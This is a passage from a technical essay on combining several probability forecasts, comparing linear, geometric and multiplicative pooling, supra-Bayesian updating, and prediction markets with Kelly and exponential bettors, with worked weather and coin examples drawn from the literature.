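The geometric pool's sensitivity to confident forecasts makes its weights harder to learn from experience. If any component with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, so does the pool, and a very small probability has almost the same effect. Neyman and Roughgarden show how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose two components with equal weights are to make 1,000 predictions. On the first, one component gives the actual outcome a probability of 2 to the power −1,000, and the other gives it one half. The geometric pool loses about 500 bits, compared with 1 for the other component and 2 for a linear pool. If the other component predicts perfectly from then on, the geometric pool can never catch up, however quickly its weights shift.

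No learning method can rule this out if an adversary controls both the forecasts and the outcomes. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require every component to be calibrated. In each round their algorithm picks the weights, and an adversary who knows them then picks a joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. The adversary can correlate the components' forecasts in any way that leaves each one calibrated. The algorithm has to pick its weights before it receives the forecasts, because otherwise it could choose weights that produce almost any number. With forecasts of 90% and 50%, for example, it could choose weights that gave 70%, and so imitate a linear pool.

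After each round, the algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Calibration makes disastrous losses rare, since when a calibrated component gives an outcome one chance in a million, that outcome occurs only one time in a million. An adversary can still cause large losses by making a component with little weight the best informed, but each such loss raises that component's weight and makes the tactic harder to repeat.

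They measure the algorithm by its *regret*, which is its total log loss minus that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the expected regret grows no faster than √T × log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Since fixed weights can put everything on one component, the algorithm also does nearly as well as the best component in the long run. The same bound holds if the components are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates an outcome's probability by more than a constant factor.

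This is weaker than the logarithmic bound for the linear pool, which doesn't require calibrated components. Neyman and Roughgarden argue that calibration is a reasonable requirement for neural networks, since several studies have found that networks trained on log loss are well calibrated. Learning the weights needn't stop pooling from commuting with updating, because the weights change only between questions, not while the components update on any one question.

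### Shared independence

Laura and Ray, the two advisers to the central bank, each treat damage to the labour market and damage to real estate as independent. An arithmetic average of their probabilities makes them dependent. An equal-weight geometric pool keeps the two kinds of damage independent, giving limited damage a probability of 0.5 in each sector and 0.25 in both. But the 0.25 overrides the advisers' agreement that limited damage in both sectors has a probability of only 0.09.

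*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 1999) extends the result to large networks. A *Markov network* links events that influence one another directly. Once we know the states of an event's neighbours, the other events add no information about it. If all the components accept the same network, their geometric pool fits that network, even if they disagree about every number in it. If their networks differ, the pool needs only the links that appear in at least one of them.

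When the components agree on a sparse network, geometric averaging preserves it, which can save a great deal of memory. A full distribution over 30 yes/no events contains about a billion probabilities, while a network in which each event has few neighbours might need a few hundred numbers. A linear pool of the same components generally needs links between all the events.

Geometric averaging does not preserve some independencies that the components agree on. Pennock and Wellman's example is a pair of independent causes with a common effect. Suppose two components agree that frost and fog are independent and that each has a probability of 0.5. They also agree on the probability of a road accident, except when there is both frost and fog, in which case one assigns 0.9 and the other 0.1. An equal-weight geometric pool over all combinations of the three events gives frost and fog a probability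 of 0.444 each. It gives both together 0.167, but independence would require 0.198.

Pennock and Wellman prove that no rule can preserve every independence of this kind if it also respects unanimity, satisfies the likelihood principle and lets no single component determine the result. The failure is therefore not a reason to prefer the linear pool, though it is still odd that a disagreement about accidents makes frost less probable.

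### Finer categories, different answers

The same thing happens whenever a reasoner splits an event into parts that its components disagree about. With two equally weighted components, the total that the geometric pool assigns to event E before rescaling is

Σₓ √(P₁(x)P₂(x)) = √(P₁(E)P₂(E)) × Σₓ √(P₁(x | E)P₂(x | E))

where both sums run over the outcomes x in E. The first factor on the right is what E would get as a single outcome. The second is 1 if the components agree about the proportions within E, and less than 1 if they don't. Splitting an event can therefore lower its pooled probability but never raise it, and whatever it loses goes to the other events.

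This is why the pooled probability of dry weather is 0.10 when the outcomes are wet and dry, but 0.150 when they are rain, snow and dry. A thinks wet weather will almost certainly mean rain, and B thinks it will almost certainly mean snow, so the second factor is 0.629. Splitting wet into rain and snow therefore cuts its total from 0.9 to 0.566, and rescaling then raises the probability of dry. This increase makes the concert ticket worth buying, although the reasoner has learned nothing about the weather.

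Mennen's post makes this objection with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Pooling each outcome separately against "anything else" gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. Pooling over all three at once gives each 33.3%, as symmetry requires. A commenter suggested rescaling the separate figures to add up to 100%. The reply was that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two, and that asking could only push it up. Evidence can't predictably raise a probability in this way, because a reasoner that knows its probability will rise should raise it now.

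Another forum post, *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, attributes the problem to merging outcomes instead. Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, with equal probability. Seeing heads is then evidence against "fair". If the alternative is a coin with tails on both sides, seeing heads proves that the coin is fair. So no single likelihood ratio can summarize the evidence from seeing heads about whether the coin is fair, because the ratio depends on how the probability of "not fair" is divided among its cases. The post concludes that a reasoner should combine evidence first and merge outcomes afterwards.

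That is good advice, but it is only a partial defense of the geometric pool. A single Bayesian reasoner knows how it divides "not fair" among the cases, so it can calculate the right likelihood ratio for the merged question and get the same answer whether or not it merges the cases. Two components that divide "not fair" differently have no such common answer, and the geometric pool's result depends on whether the reasoner merges the cases.

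### Pooling at the finest level

Defenders of the rule usually reply that the reasoner should pool over the finest partition, meaning the most detailed list of outcomes it has, and then add the results to get the probabilities of broader events. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, discuss a result by Baccelli and Stewart that supports this. Suppose two people with the same prior consider two coin tosses. One sees the first toss land heads, and the other sees the second land tails. If they pool geometrically over the four possible sequences, only heads-then-tails has a positive probability for both, so it gets a probability of 1, which is what someone who had seen both tosses would conclude. An arithmetic average would give it only one third in Pettigrew and Weisberg's example.

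Pooling over hypotheses about the coin's bias gives a different result. If one person sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30 heads in another 100, the geometric pool of their opinions matches what someone would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. This belief has the right proportion of heads but reflects only half the evidence. Undercounting the evidence helps if the two pool repeatedly, because it stops them from counting old tosses again. Pooling over sequences gives the perfect result, but it requires each person to report a probability for every sequence. The zeros in that report already reveal what they saw, so it would be easier to share the evidence itself.

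A comment on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows that geometric averaging still gives consistent results for a continuous quantity such as temperature. If the components pool their probability densities, the result doesn't depend on how the quantity is scaled, so a reasoner can work in Celsius, Fahrenheit or the cube of either. The same comment traces the inconsistency from merging events entirely to the components' differing beliefs within the merged event. A new distinction therefore doesn't change the result if all the components divide the event in the same proportions.

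Reasoners that keep refining their concepts will also draw distinctions that their components disagree about. Suppose the weather reasoner repeatedly splits every kind of wet weather into two subtypes, and each time A gives 8/9 of the probability to one subtype and B gives 8/9 to the other. With geometric averaging, each round of splitting multiplies the total for wet weather, before normalization, by 0.629. Over five rounds, the pooled probability of dry weather rises from 0.10 to 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.42 and 0.53. The reasoner then considers dry weather more likely than not, although A and B have both given it 0.10 throughout.

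If the splitting never ends, there is no finest partition to pool over. The pooled probability of dry weather approaches 1 as A's and B's distributions over kinds of wet weather overlap less and less. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels avoids this problem, and so does any reasoner whose components disagree only about distinctions it already draws. A reasoner that is still learning new distinctions could choose one partition and always pool over that, but A's and B's opinions don't determine whether it should choose "wet or dry" or "rain, snow or dry".

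## The case for treating each component's opinion as evidence

When a thermometer reads 3 degrees, a forecaster asks how probable that reading would be at each possible true temperature and then applies Bayes' rule, rather than averaging the reading with an earlier guess. A *supra-Bayesian* reasoner treats its components' opinions in the same way. If component A gives snow a probability of 0.7, the reasoner conditions its own prior on the fact that A did so. On this view, no pooling rule is fundamental. A rule such as the linear pool is at best a shortcut, correct when it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule.

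### Opinions as instrument readings

In *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, Winkler (1968) considered a decision maker who knows little about some quantity and must combine several experts' distributions. According to the history in *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016), Morris set out a Bayesian treatment in 1974, and Keeney and Raiffa named it in 1976. Lindley, French and others built statistical models of experts along these lines in the 1980s.

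If the components report r₁ to rₙ, the reasoner's new probability for outcome x is

P(x | r₁, …, rₙ) = P(x) × P(r₁, …, rₙ | x) ÷ P(r₁, …, rₙ)

The second factor is the probability that the components would report these numbers if x were true. A reasoner can estimate this from a record of past forecasts. Suppose the record covers 100 days that were followed by snow and 100 that were not, and component A reported a 0.7 probability of snow on 28 days in the first group and 12 in the second. A report of 0.7 is then 7/3 times as probable if snow is coming as if it is not, so a reasoner with an even prior should move to 0.7. If A had reported 0.7 on 20 days in each group, the report would not be evidence either way. If the counts were 12 and 28, the report would be evidence against snow, and the reasoner should move to 0.3.

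These likelihoods serve the same purpose as weights in an average, and they have a definite meaning. Genest and Zidek (1986) complained in *Combining Probability Distributions* that weights distinguish between experts only "in vague, somewhat ill defined ways".

Morris (1977), in *Combining Expert Judgments*, proved that a decision maker who consults a single expert and considers that expert calibrated should multiply the expert's probabilities by the prior and rescale.

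### Deriving the multiplicative pool

*Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2010) shows that in one important case, a reasoner with several components needs much less than a probability for every combination of their reports. Suppose all the components start from the same prior π. Component i then sees private evidence Eᵢ and updates to Pᵢ(x) = P(x | Eᵢ). The pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, so once we know whether it will snow, one component's evidence gives us no further information about another's. The reasoner wants the probabilities it would have if it had seen all the evidence itself.

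By Bayes' rule, and leaving the rescaling until the end, the probability of x is proportional to

π(x) × P(E₁ and … and Eₙ | x)

Independence splits the second factor:

π(x) × P(E₁ | x) × … × P(Eₙ | x)

The reasoner doesn't know P(Eᵢ | x), but it can run component i's update backwards. Since Pᵢ(x) = π(x) × P(Eᵢ | x) ÷ P(Eᵢ),

P(Eᵢ | x) = P(Eᵢ) × Pᵢ(x) ÷ π(x)

Substituting this for every component gives

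π(x) × [P₁(x) ÷ π(x)] × … × [Pₙ(x) ÷ π(x)]

times P(E₁) × … × P(Eₙ), which is the same for every outcome and disappears when the reasoner rescales. What remains is the multiplicative pool.

The formula no longer contains the evidence itself. A component that analyses satellite images can pass on everything its images show about tomorrow's weather by sending two short lists of probabilities, one from before it saw them and one from after.

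Dietrich assumes independence given the outcome because outright independence would be implausible. If two instruments both respond to approaching snow, a high reading on one makes a high reading on the other more likely. The derivation requires only that the weather account for all of this connection.

If the prior for snow is one half, two reports of 0.7 combine to 0.845, because each contributes a likelihood ratio of 7/3. A third such report would raise the probability to 0.927. The result depends heavily on where the components started:

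| Shared prior for snow | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled probability if both report 0.7 | 0.980 | 0.927 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.377 |

If the prior was 0.7, neither component's evidence has favoured either answer, and the pooled probability stays at 0.7. If it was 0.9, both components have seen evidence against snow, and their combined evidence brings the pooled probability below one half. A higher prior leads to a lower result because, as Dietrich points out, the reports stay fixed in this comparison, so a higher prior means that the evidence behind them gave snow less support. A rule that uses only the two current opinions gives the same result in all five cases.

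The derivation also shows how finely the reasoner should divide the outcomes, which the geometric pool does not determine. The components' evidence should be independent given each outcome. In the weather example, the multiplicative pool gives dry weather a probability of 0.059. If the reasoner first merged rain and snow into "wet", with a prior of 2/3, the same formula would give 0.024. That figure is wrong because the evidence is not independent given wet weather. A's evidence favours rain and B's favours snow, so a wet day is less likely to produce both than the formula assumes.

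### Synergy

Easwaran and colleagues use the word *synergy* for a pooled probability that lies outside the range of the individual opinions, such as 0.845 from two reports of 0.7. If a doctor is 97% sure of a dose and a colleague is 96% sure, their odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, which multiply to about 776 to 1. The doctor's confidence should therefore rise above 99.8%, since two careful people are very unlikely to have independently made a serious mistake about the dose.

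The general argument for synergy requires much less than the full formula. Suppose two people watch a horse race, and each is 80% sure that the same horse won. One of them hears the other report 80%, and thinks that report was more likely if the horse won than if it lost. By Bayes' rule, the report must raise the listener's confidence, whatever it was before. The listener would stay at 80% only if they thought the report was equally likely either way, and therefore not evidence.

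Easwaran and colleagues also use a horse race to argue against marginalization. Suppose three horses run, and two spectators with separate evidence both give horse A 1/3, horse B almost 2/3 and horse C almost nothing. Together they have strong reason to favour B. Since C has almost no probability to lose, B can gain only at A's expense, and multiplying the spectators' probabilities and rescaling gives A about 0.2 and B about 0.8. But if both spectators had given every horse 1/3, A should stay at 1/3. So the pooled probability of A must depend on more than their opinions about A.

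If jurors are independent and each is 80% reliable, every vote multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so only the margin of votes matters. Ten votes to none is exactly as strong as 1,010 votes to 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues accept this strange result, given the assumptions. But 2,010 such jurors should split about 1,600 to 400, so a near tie would be overwhelming evidence that they are not independent and 80% reliable. A full supra-Bayesian would revise its opinion of the verdict and also its opinion of the jurors, which the product formula cannot revise.

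### When the assumptions fail

Multiplying gives exactly the Bayesian answer if four conditions hold. The first is that the components share a prior, and the second is that each has updated on its evidence by Bayes' rule. The third is that the whole accepts each component's judgment of how probable its evidence was under each outcome. The fourth is that the components' pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the outcome.

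Suppose first that the priors differ. Component A started at 0.5 and component B at 0.2, and both now report 0.7. A's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 7/3. B's odds rose from 1:4 to 7:3, so its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 28/3. Dietrich handles this case by dividing each report by that component's prior and multiplying the results by a prior for the whole. If the whole starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.956. If it wrongly assumed that B had also started at 0.5, it would end at 0.845.

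The whole also needs its own prior, and Dietrich favours a geometric pool of the components' priors. The components had no private evidence when they held those priors, so the case for geometric pooling applies. With this choice, a new piece of evidence also has the same effect whether one component receives it privately or all of them receive it and update their priors too. In the example, the pooled prior is 1/3 and the final probability is 0.916.

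Miscalibration is a different problem. Suppose a component's record has equally many snowy and snowless days, and it snowed on only 70% of the days to which the component gave a 0.9 probability of snow. Two such reports, if independent, justify a probability of 0.845, but the formula treats each 0.9 as accurate and gives 0.988. A full supra-Bayesian avoids this error because it uses the component's record instead of its stated confidence.

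Easwaran and colleagues work out what a reasoner must believe about a component for multiplication to be right. They study a rule they call *upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others", which multiplies the probabilities and rescales without correcting for a prior. It is the same as the multiplicative pool with a uniform prior. For a yes/no claim, upco agrees with Bayes' rule if the probabilities of hearing a report of q when the claim is true and when it is false are in the ratio q to 1 − q. For example, a component that rounds to the nearest tenth might report 0.7 with probability 7/55 if the claim is true and 3/55 if it is false. The component can also usually report something near 0.5, as long as a report of 0.7 remains 7/3 times as probable when the claim is true as when it is false.

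When there are many outcomes, this kind of requirement has to hold between every pair, which is harder to satisfy. Suppose two friends are working out their share of a restaurant bill. One is 90% sure that their share is $385, and gives 5% each to $386 and $44. Upco treats this as equally good evidence for $386 and for $44. But a small slip could turn $386 into $385, while it would take a very strange mistake to turn $44 into $385.

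Upco can overstate a probability when the components' opinions are dependent, even if no component has made a mistake. Suppose three components give a claim probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 based on independent evidence. Upco combines these into 0.9. If the two components at 0.6 first pool their opinions, both move to 0.69. Upco then gives 0.95 for all three, because it counts each of those two opinions twice. To correct this, the reasoner has to know what evidence the components share.

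Upco counts shared evidence once for every component that received it. This is harmless if the evidence only rules out some of the listed outcomes, because ruling out rain twice has the same effect as ruling it out once.

### When the whole knows little about its components

A reasoner may know too little to say how probable each report would be. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, investigated what Bayes' theorem still implies when the decision maker has only a partial model of the experts. If the experts are independent given the truth, they derive a product formula. If the decision maker can specify only the mean of the reports to expect, and the formula has to satisfy a consistency condition, they get a linear one:

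new probability = λ₀p + λ₁q₁ + … + λₙqₙ

Here p is the decision maker's prior for the claim, q₁ to qₙ are the reports, and the λs are constants.

The formula is linear because a reasoner's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have after hearing the reports. If the reasoner knows only the reports' mean, this equality has to hold however the reports are spread around that mean. It does for a linear formula, whose average depends only on the mean, but a curved formula would satisfy it only for some spreads.

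With one component whose reports have a mean of m, the formula becomes p + λ(q − m). Suppose the prior p for snow is 0.5, λ is 0.4, and m is 0.8 because the component tends to exaggerate. A report q of 0.7 is then lower than the reasoner expected and reduces the probability of snow to 0.46, whereas an ordinary average of 0.5 and 0.7 would fall between those two numbers.

Unlike the argument from rival hypotheses, this defense of a linear formula doesn't require any component to be right. It is also compatible with the proof that no prior supports averaging the opinions of two experts who might disagree. That proof concerns a reasoner that would fully adopt either expert's opinion if it heard only that expert, whereas a reasoner with a λ of 0.4 would move only part of the way toward it. Genest and Schervish justify a linear formula for a reasoner that knows very little about its components,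 but a good record of their past reports would justify a sharper formula.

### When geometric pooling gives the Bayesian answer

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, prove that under certain conditions geometric pooling always gives the supra-Bayesian answer, and that any pooling rule which always does so must agree with it. This seems to contradict Dietrich's derivation, but their assumptions remove the conflict:

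- There are finitely many possible states of the world. The components know that they started from a common prior, which gives every state a positive probability. (Lindley called this last requirement "Cromwell's rule".)
- Each component privately learns that the true state belongs to some set of states. What it learns is always true, and the states are detailed enough to express it.
- The pieces of evidence that a component might receive are mutually exclusive and together cover every state. All the components know what evidence each of them might receive.
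- Each component updates by Bayes' rule and announces its probability for every state, not just for the event of interest.

Under these assumptions, a component's new distribution is the prior with some states deleted and the rest scaled up. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for rain and 0.2 each for snow, hail and dry weather. One component learns that it will not be dry, so it gives rain 0.5 and snow and hail 0.25 each. Another learns that it will not hail, so it gives rain 0.5 and snow and dry weather 0.25 each. A reasoner that knew both facts would give rain 2/3 and snow 1/3.

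The geometric pool gives the same result. Hail and dry weather get zero because one component rules each of them out. Both components give rain 0.5 and snow 0.25, so the ratio of rain to snow stays 2 to 1 for any positive weights that sum to 1.

The multiplicative pool gives the same odds. Before rescaling, rain gets 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 0.625 and snow gets 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.2 = 0.3125, or 2 to 1. The two pools match because every component's distribution is proportional to the prior on the states that no component has ruled out. The geometric pool raises the prior to the sum of the weights, which is 1. The multiplicative pool of n components multiplies by the prior n times and divides by it n − 1 times, which also leaves a power of 1. Upco doesn't divide by the prior, so it would give rain odds of 4 to 1 over snow. The evidence is independent given the state, because the exact state determines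 what each component learns.

The two rules give different results when the outcomes are too coarse to determine what evidence was seen. The satellite image that A saw has a probability of 0.40 before rain, not 0 or 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to pooling over rain, snow and dry weather, and the multiplicative pool is correct. To apply the theorem, the reasoner would have to pool over every combination of weather and image. Baccelli and Stewart acknowledge that such detailed reports reveal the evidence, and they describe their condition as a low bar. The linear pool still fails to meet it unless all the components have learned the same thing.

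Instead of sharing a prior exactly, the components only need distributions that are proportional to one another on the states that none of them has ruled out.

### Consulting components in any order

A reasoner that hears the same opinions in a different order should normally reach the same conclusion. Easwaran and colleagues show that with repeated averaging, the order can change the result. Suppose a person at 0.3 meets someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.8, splitting the difference each time. The person ends at 0.6, but would end at 0.525 if the meetings happened in the opposite order. Averaging all three at once gives 0.533. Upco gives 0.63 in every case. A reasoner that averages could avoid the problem by keeping count of the opinions heard so far and averaging over all of them.

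That remedy is less obvious when the opinions concern different claims. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) examine this case in *Jeffrey Pooling*. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that candidates X and Y both win their seats, 10% that only X does, 20% that only Y does, and 40% that neither does. One newspaper column gives X an 80% chance and another gives Y a 60% chance. After each column, the reader pools their own probability for that candidate with the column's, then adjusts their other probabilities by *Jeffrey conditionalization*. After the column about X, for example, this does not change Y's chances if X wins or Y's chances if X loses.

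If the reader pools by equal averaging, the probability that Y wins ends at 59% if the column about X comes first and 63% if it comes second. With upco, it ends at 72% either way. The four possibilities start in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. For the column about X, upco multiplies the two cases in which X wins by 8 and the others by 2. For the column about Y, it multiplies the two cases in which Y wins by 6 and the others by 4. The result is the same whichever multiplication comes first.

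Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always behaves like this and also meets four conditions. If one opinion stays at 0.5, raising the other must raise the result. The result must not jump as an opinion changes. Swapping the two opinions must not change the result, and two opinions of 0.5 must combine to 0.5.

The requirement about two opinions of 0.5 assumes something about the prior. If both components started at 0.1 and independent evidence brought each of them to 0.5, the claim's probability should be 0.9. A multiplicative pool that corrects for this prior meets the other three conditions, and its result doesn't depend on the order either. So the need for a consistent result supports multiplication in general, but it supports upco in particular only if a component reports 0.5 when it has no evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg say that no rule is best for every purpose.

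A uniform starting point is more natural for some questions about chances. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Dietrich with showing that upco effectively adds one party's evidence to the other's when their opinions concern an objective chance. In the earlier example, two people saw 70 and 30 heads in 100 tosses each, and their geometric pool reflected only half the evidence. If both started with a uniform prior over the coin's bias, upco gives the opinion of someone who saw all 200 tosses.

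### Whose prior, and whose model?

A supra-Bayesian needs a prior and a model of how each component forms its opinions. Dietrich and List find it unclear where such a rich model could come from, or how a group could agree on one. Dietrich adds that agreeing on it might be a harder pooling problem than the original. The model is also large. If one person assigns probabilities to four possibilities using only multiples of 0.25, Easwaran and colleagues count 35 possible opinions, which makes 140 combinations of opinion and fact. If two people use multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000 combinations.

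The objection is more serious for a mind made of parts than for a committee. If the mind consists only of its components, it has no separate observer who could hold the prior. Using one component's prior would give that component authority over the rest. Adding an overseer would turn the theory into one about a single Bayesian agent that uses the components' opinions as evidence.

The reasoner can sometimes use the components' own prior. If several copies of one network each read a different document, they started from the same state and so share a prior. Harsanyi held that all differences of belief between rational agents come from differences in information, which would make a common prior available in every case. Dietrich disagrees, and notes that even if Harsanyi were right, people do not remember the prior they held before birth.

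The designer of an artificial reasoner can also measure much of what the model requires by giving each component thousands of questions with known answers and counting how often it reports 0.7 when the answer is yes. But this record is useful only for similar questions, and a new component doesn't have one. Easwaran and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a professor you have just met, whose opinions you had no reason to think about beforehand.

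Pettigrew and Weisberg say that a reasoner should condition on its components' reports if it can, and use a simpler rule if it lacks the necessary probabilities or computing power. A reasoner that refuses to model its components still makes assumptions about them. If one component reports 0.7, then another reports 0.7, and the reasoner stays at 0.7, it is assuming that the second report adds no evidence, which may be false.

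But treating shared evidence as independent can be a much worse mistake than averaging independent evidence. Suppose ten components start from an even prior, read the same evidence and all correctly report 0.7. Averaging leaves the probability at 0.7, while multiplying their odds raises it above 0.9997, which adds an average of about 2.8 bits of log loss per prediction. If their evidence were independent instead, averaging would add only about 0.5 bits.

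## The case for letting components bet

A supra-Bayesian has to model its components before it can use their reports. A reasoner could instead let the components bet against one another and adopt the resulting prices as its own probabilities. In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proposed combining people's opinions this way, on the model of racetrack odds. The designer still chooses how much money each component starts with, but after that the components can gain or lose influence through their bets.

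### Prices as probabilities

Suppose the components can trade shares in tomorrow's weather. A rain share pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and snow and dry shares work the same way. If the three shares together cost 0.90, a component could buy one of each and make a certain profit of 0.10, because exactly one will pay. If they cost more than 1, it could profit by selling one of each. Such trades push the total price to 1, so the prices form a probability distribution.

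The market is in equilibrium when every component holds the shares it wants at the current prices and every purchase has a matching sale. What a component wants depends on its beliefs and its attitude to risk. Economists describe that attitude with a *utility function*, which gives how much the component values having each amount of money. If each extra unit of money adds less value than the one before, the component is risk-averse. Of two common utility functions for risk-averse bettors, one turns the market into a linear pool and the other turns it into a geometric pool.

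### Kelly bettors and the linear pool

A *Kelly bettor* maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. The usual reason, given in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), is that over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor is almost certain to end up richer than a bettor with the same beliefs and a different strategy.

Let component i have wealth Wᵢ, and let all the components' wealth add up to 1. We can assume that it spends all its money on shares, since owning one share of each kind is as good as holding cash. If it spends rᵢ(x) on outcome x at price c(x), it gets rᵢ(x) ÷ c(x) shares, and that is its wealth if x happens. Its expected log wealth is therefore

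Σₓ Pᵢ(x) × log[rᵢ(x) ÷ c(x)]

At the best allocation, moving a little money from one outcome to another makes no difference. That requires Pᵢ(x) ÷ rᵢ(x) to be the same for every outcome, so rᵢ(x) = WᵢPᵢ(x). A Kelly bettor therefore divides its money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, whatever the prices are.

The winning shares have to pay out exactly the money that the components put in, which is 1. So the sum of rᵢ(x) ÷ c(x) over all components is 1, and

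c(x) = W₁P₁(x) + … + WₙPₙ(x)

This is a linear pool in which each component's weight is its wealth. *Machine Learning Markets* (Storkey, 2011) derives it for any number of outcomes.

In the weather example, suppose A and B each have 0.50. A spends 0.40 on rain, 0.05 on snow and 0.05 on dry, and B spends 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05. The prices are then 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. A's 0.05 buys one ninth of a snow share and B's 0.40 buys eight ninths, so if it snows, their new wealth is 1/9 and 8/9. In general, a component's wealth after outcome x is WᵢPᵢ(x) ÷ c(x), which is Bayes' rule with wealth as the prior probability that the component is right.

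Beygelzimer and colleagues also use the market to prove the linear pool's guarantee about log loss. After any number of rounds, component i's share of the money is its starting share wᵢ times e^(L − Lᵢ), where L is the total log loss of the prices and Lᵢ is the component's own, both in natural logarithms. No share can exceed 1, so L can exceed Lᵢ by at most ln(1/wᵢ).

In one simulation, 100 Kelly bettors started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1, about the probability of an event that happened half the time. Over 150 rounds, the market price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. By then, money had moved to the bettors with better forecasts, and wealth was spread across beliefs almost exactly as a Bayesian who started with a uniform prior would have spread probability.

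### The narrator, Kelly and Marge

Garrabrant's essay *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* defends Kelly betting with an argument that applies even to a single bet. The narrator has $100, gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads, and can bet on either side at even odds. Staking all $100 on heads would maximize expected money. Garrabrant instead divides the money between the narrator's two potential selves, so that one bets $60 on heads and the other $40 on tails. The two bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

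A friend, Kelly, also has $100 and gives tails 90%. She bets $90 on tails and $10 on heads, for a net bet of $80 on tails. Marge has $200 and thinks the narrator and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails 65%. She bets $130 on tails and $70 on heads, for a net bet of $60 on tails. The narrator and Kelly together also have $200, and their combined net bet is the same as Marge's.

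A group of Kelly bettors bets like one Kelly bettor with their total wealth and the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, a property Garrabrant calls *compositionality*. This property would fail if everyone staked everything on the side they thought likelier, because the narrator's and Kelly's bets would cancel out while Marge bet $200 on tails. The total bet would then depend on whether the two people counted as one agent or two.

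Suppose the coin lands heads. The narrator now has $120, Kelly has $20 and Marge has $140. On the next toss, the narrator bets $24 on heads and Kelly bets $16 on tails, for a net bet of $8 on heads. The narrator had given heads 60% and Kelly had given it 10%, so the first toss favors the narrator over Kelly by 6 to 1, which is also the ratio of their money. Marge uses this evidence to raise her probability for heads from 35% to about 53%, and she too bets $8 on heads.

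Garrabrant calls the wider approach "geometric rationality", because maximizing expected log wealth is equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean of wealth across outcomes. Despite the name, it leads to arithmetic rather than geometric pooling of beliefs, because the logarithm applies to money, not to probabilities. Each potential self controls money in proportion to its probability, and when two people form a group, their money adds up.

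The exact match depends on fair odds. If a fee reduces the winnings on each dollar staked to 95 cents, betting on both sides wastes money, and the narrator's potential selves do better by bargaining over a smaller bet on one side. At these odds, the narrator bets $17.89 on heads and Kelly bets $79.47 on tails, for a net bet of $61.58 on tails, but Marge bets only $56.32. The narrator and Kelly can match her again if they first bet with each other without paying the fee.

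*Ambiguity-Averse Aggregation under Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Norman, 2025) describes a similar result for whole economies. If everyone has logarithmic utility and can trade on every outcome, the economy behaves like one agent with a "consensus belief". More general preferences introduce an "aggregation bias".

### Exponential bettors and the geometric pool

The second kind of bettor has the utility function u(W) = −e^(−W/τ), where τ is its *risk tolerance*. A component with twice the tolerance makes bets twice as large.

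Let sᵢ(x) be the number of shares of outcome x that component i holds, with a negative number if it has sold them. We can assume that it pays for its purchases entirely with its sales. At its best position, the expected value of one more unit of money in outcome x has to be proportional to the price of x:

Pᵢ(x) × e^(−sᵢ(x)/τᵢ) = kᵢ × c(x)

where kᵢ is the same for every outcome. Taking logarithms gives

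sᵢ(x) = τᵢ × [log Pᵢ(x) − log c(x) − log kᵢ]

Purchases equal sales, so these holdings add up to zero across the components. Solving for the price gives

log c(x) = Σᵢ (τᵢ ÷ T) × log Pᵢ(x) − constant

where T is the total risk tolerance. This is a geometric pool in which each component's weight is its share of T. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, proved it for a single event and for two events that exclude each other, and Storkey extended it to many outcomes for components with equal tolerance.

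With both tolerances at 1, the prices in the weather example are 0.425 for rain, 0.425 for snow and 0.150 for dry. A buys 1.04 rain shares and sells 1.04 snow shares, and B does the reverse. Neither trades dry shares, although both expect a dry share to pay only 0.10 on average. Each expects to win its bet if the day is wet, so extra money would be worth more to it on a dry day, when it wins nothing. A dry share works as insurance because it pays on that day, and this raises its price. The price of 0.150 therefore reflects both the probability of a dry day and the value of money on that day.

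A component's wealth has no effect on these prices. Because e^(−(W + s)/τ) equals e^(−W/τ) × e^(−s/τ), current wealth W multiplies the utility of every possible bet by the same number, so the best bet stays the same. If it snows for three days, A loses 1.04 each day and keeps betting as before, going into debt if necessary. Its influence on the price never falls, so this market does not shift weight toward the components that predict better. The fixed weights also let the geometric pool commute with updating.

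Pennock and Wellman see an advantage in this result because it gives a definite meaning to weights that statisticians often choose arbitrarily. But risk tolerance measures a component's willingness to gamble, not how much it knows, so a reckless component would have a large weight even if its forecasts were useless.

They also show that exponential bettors trading on one event act together like a single "super-agent" whose risk tolerance is the sum of theirs. So Garrabrant's compositionality doesn't by itself favor the linear pool. The two markets differ more in what happens after the bets pay out and when a component is copied. Two copies of a Kelly bettor, sharing the original's money, have the same total influence as the original, whereas two copies of an exponential bettor, each with the original's risk tolerance, have twice its influence.

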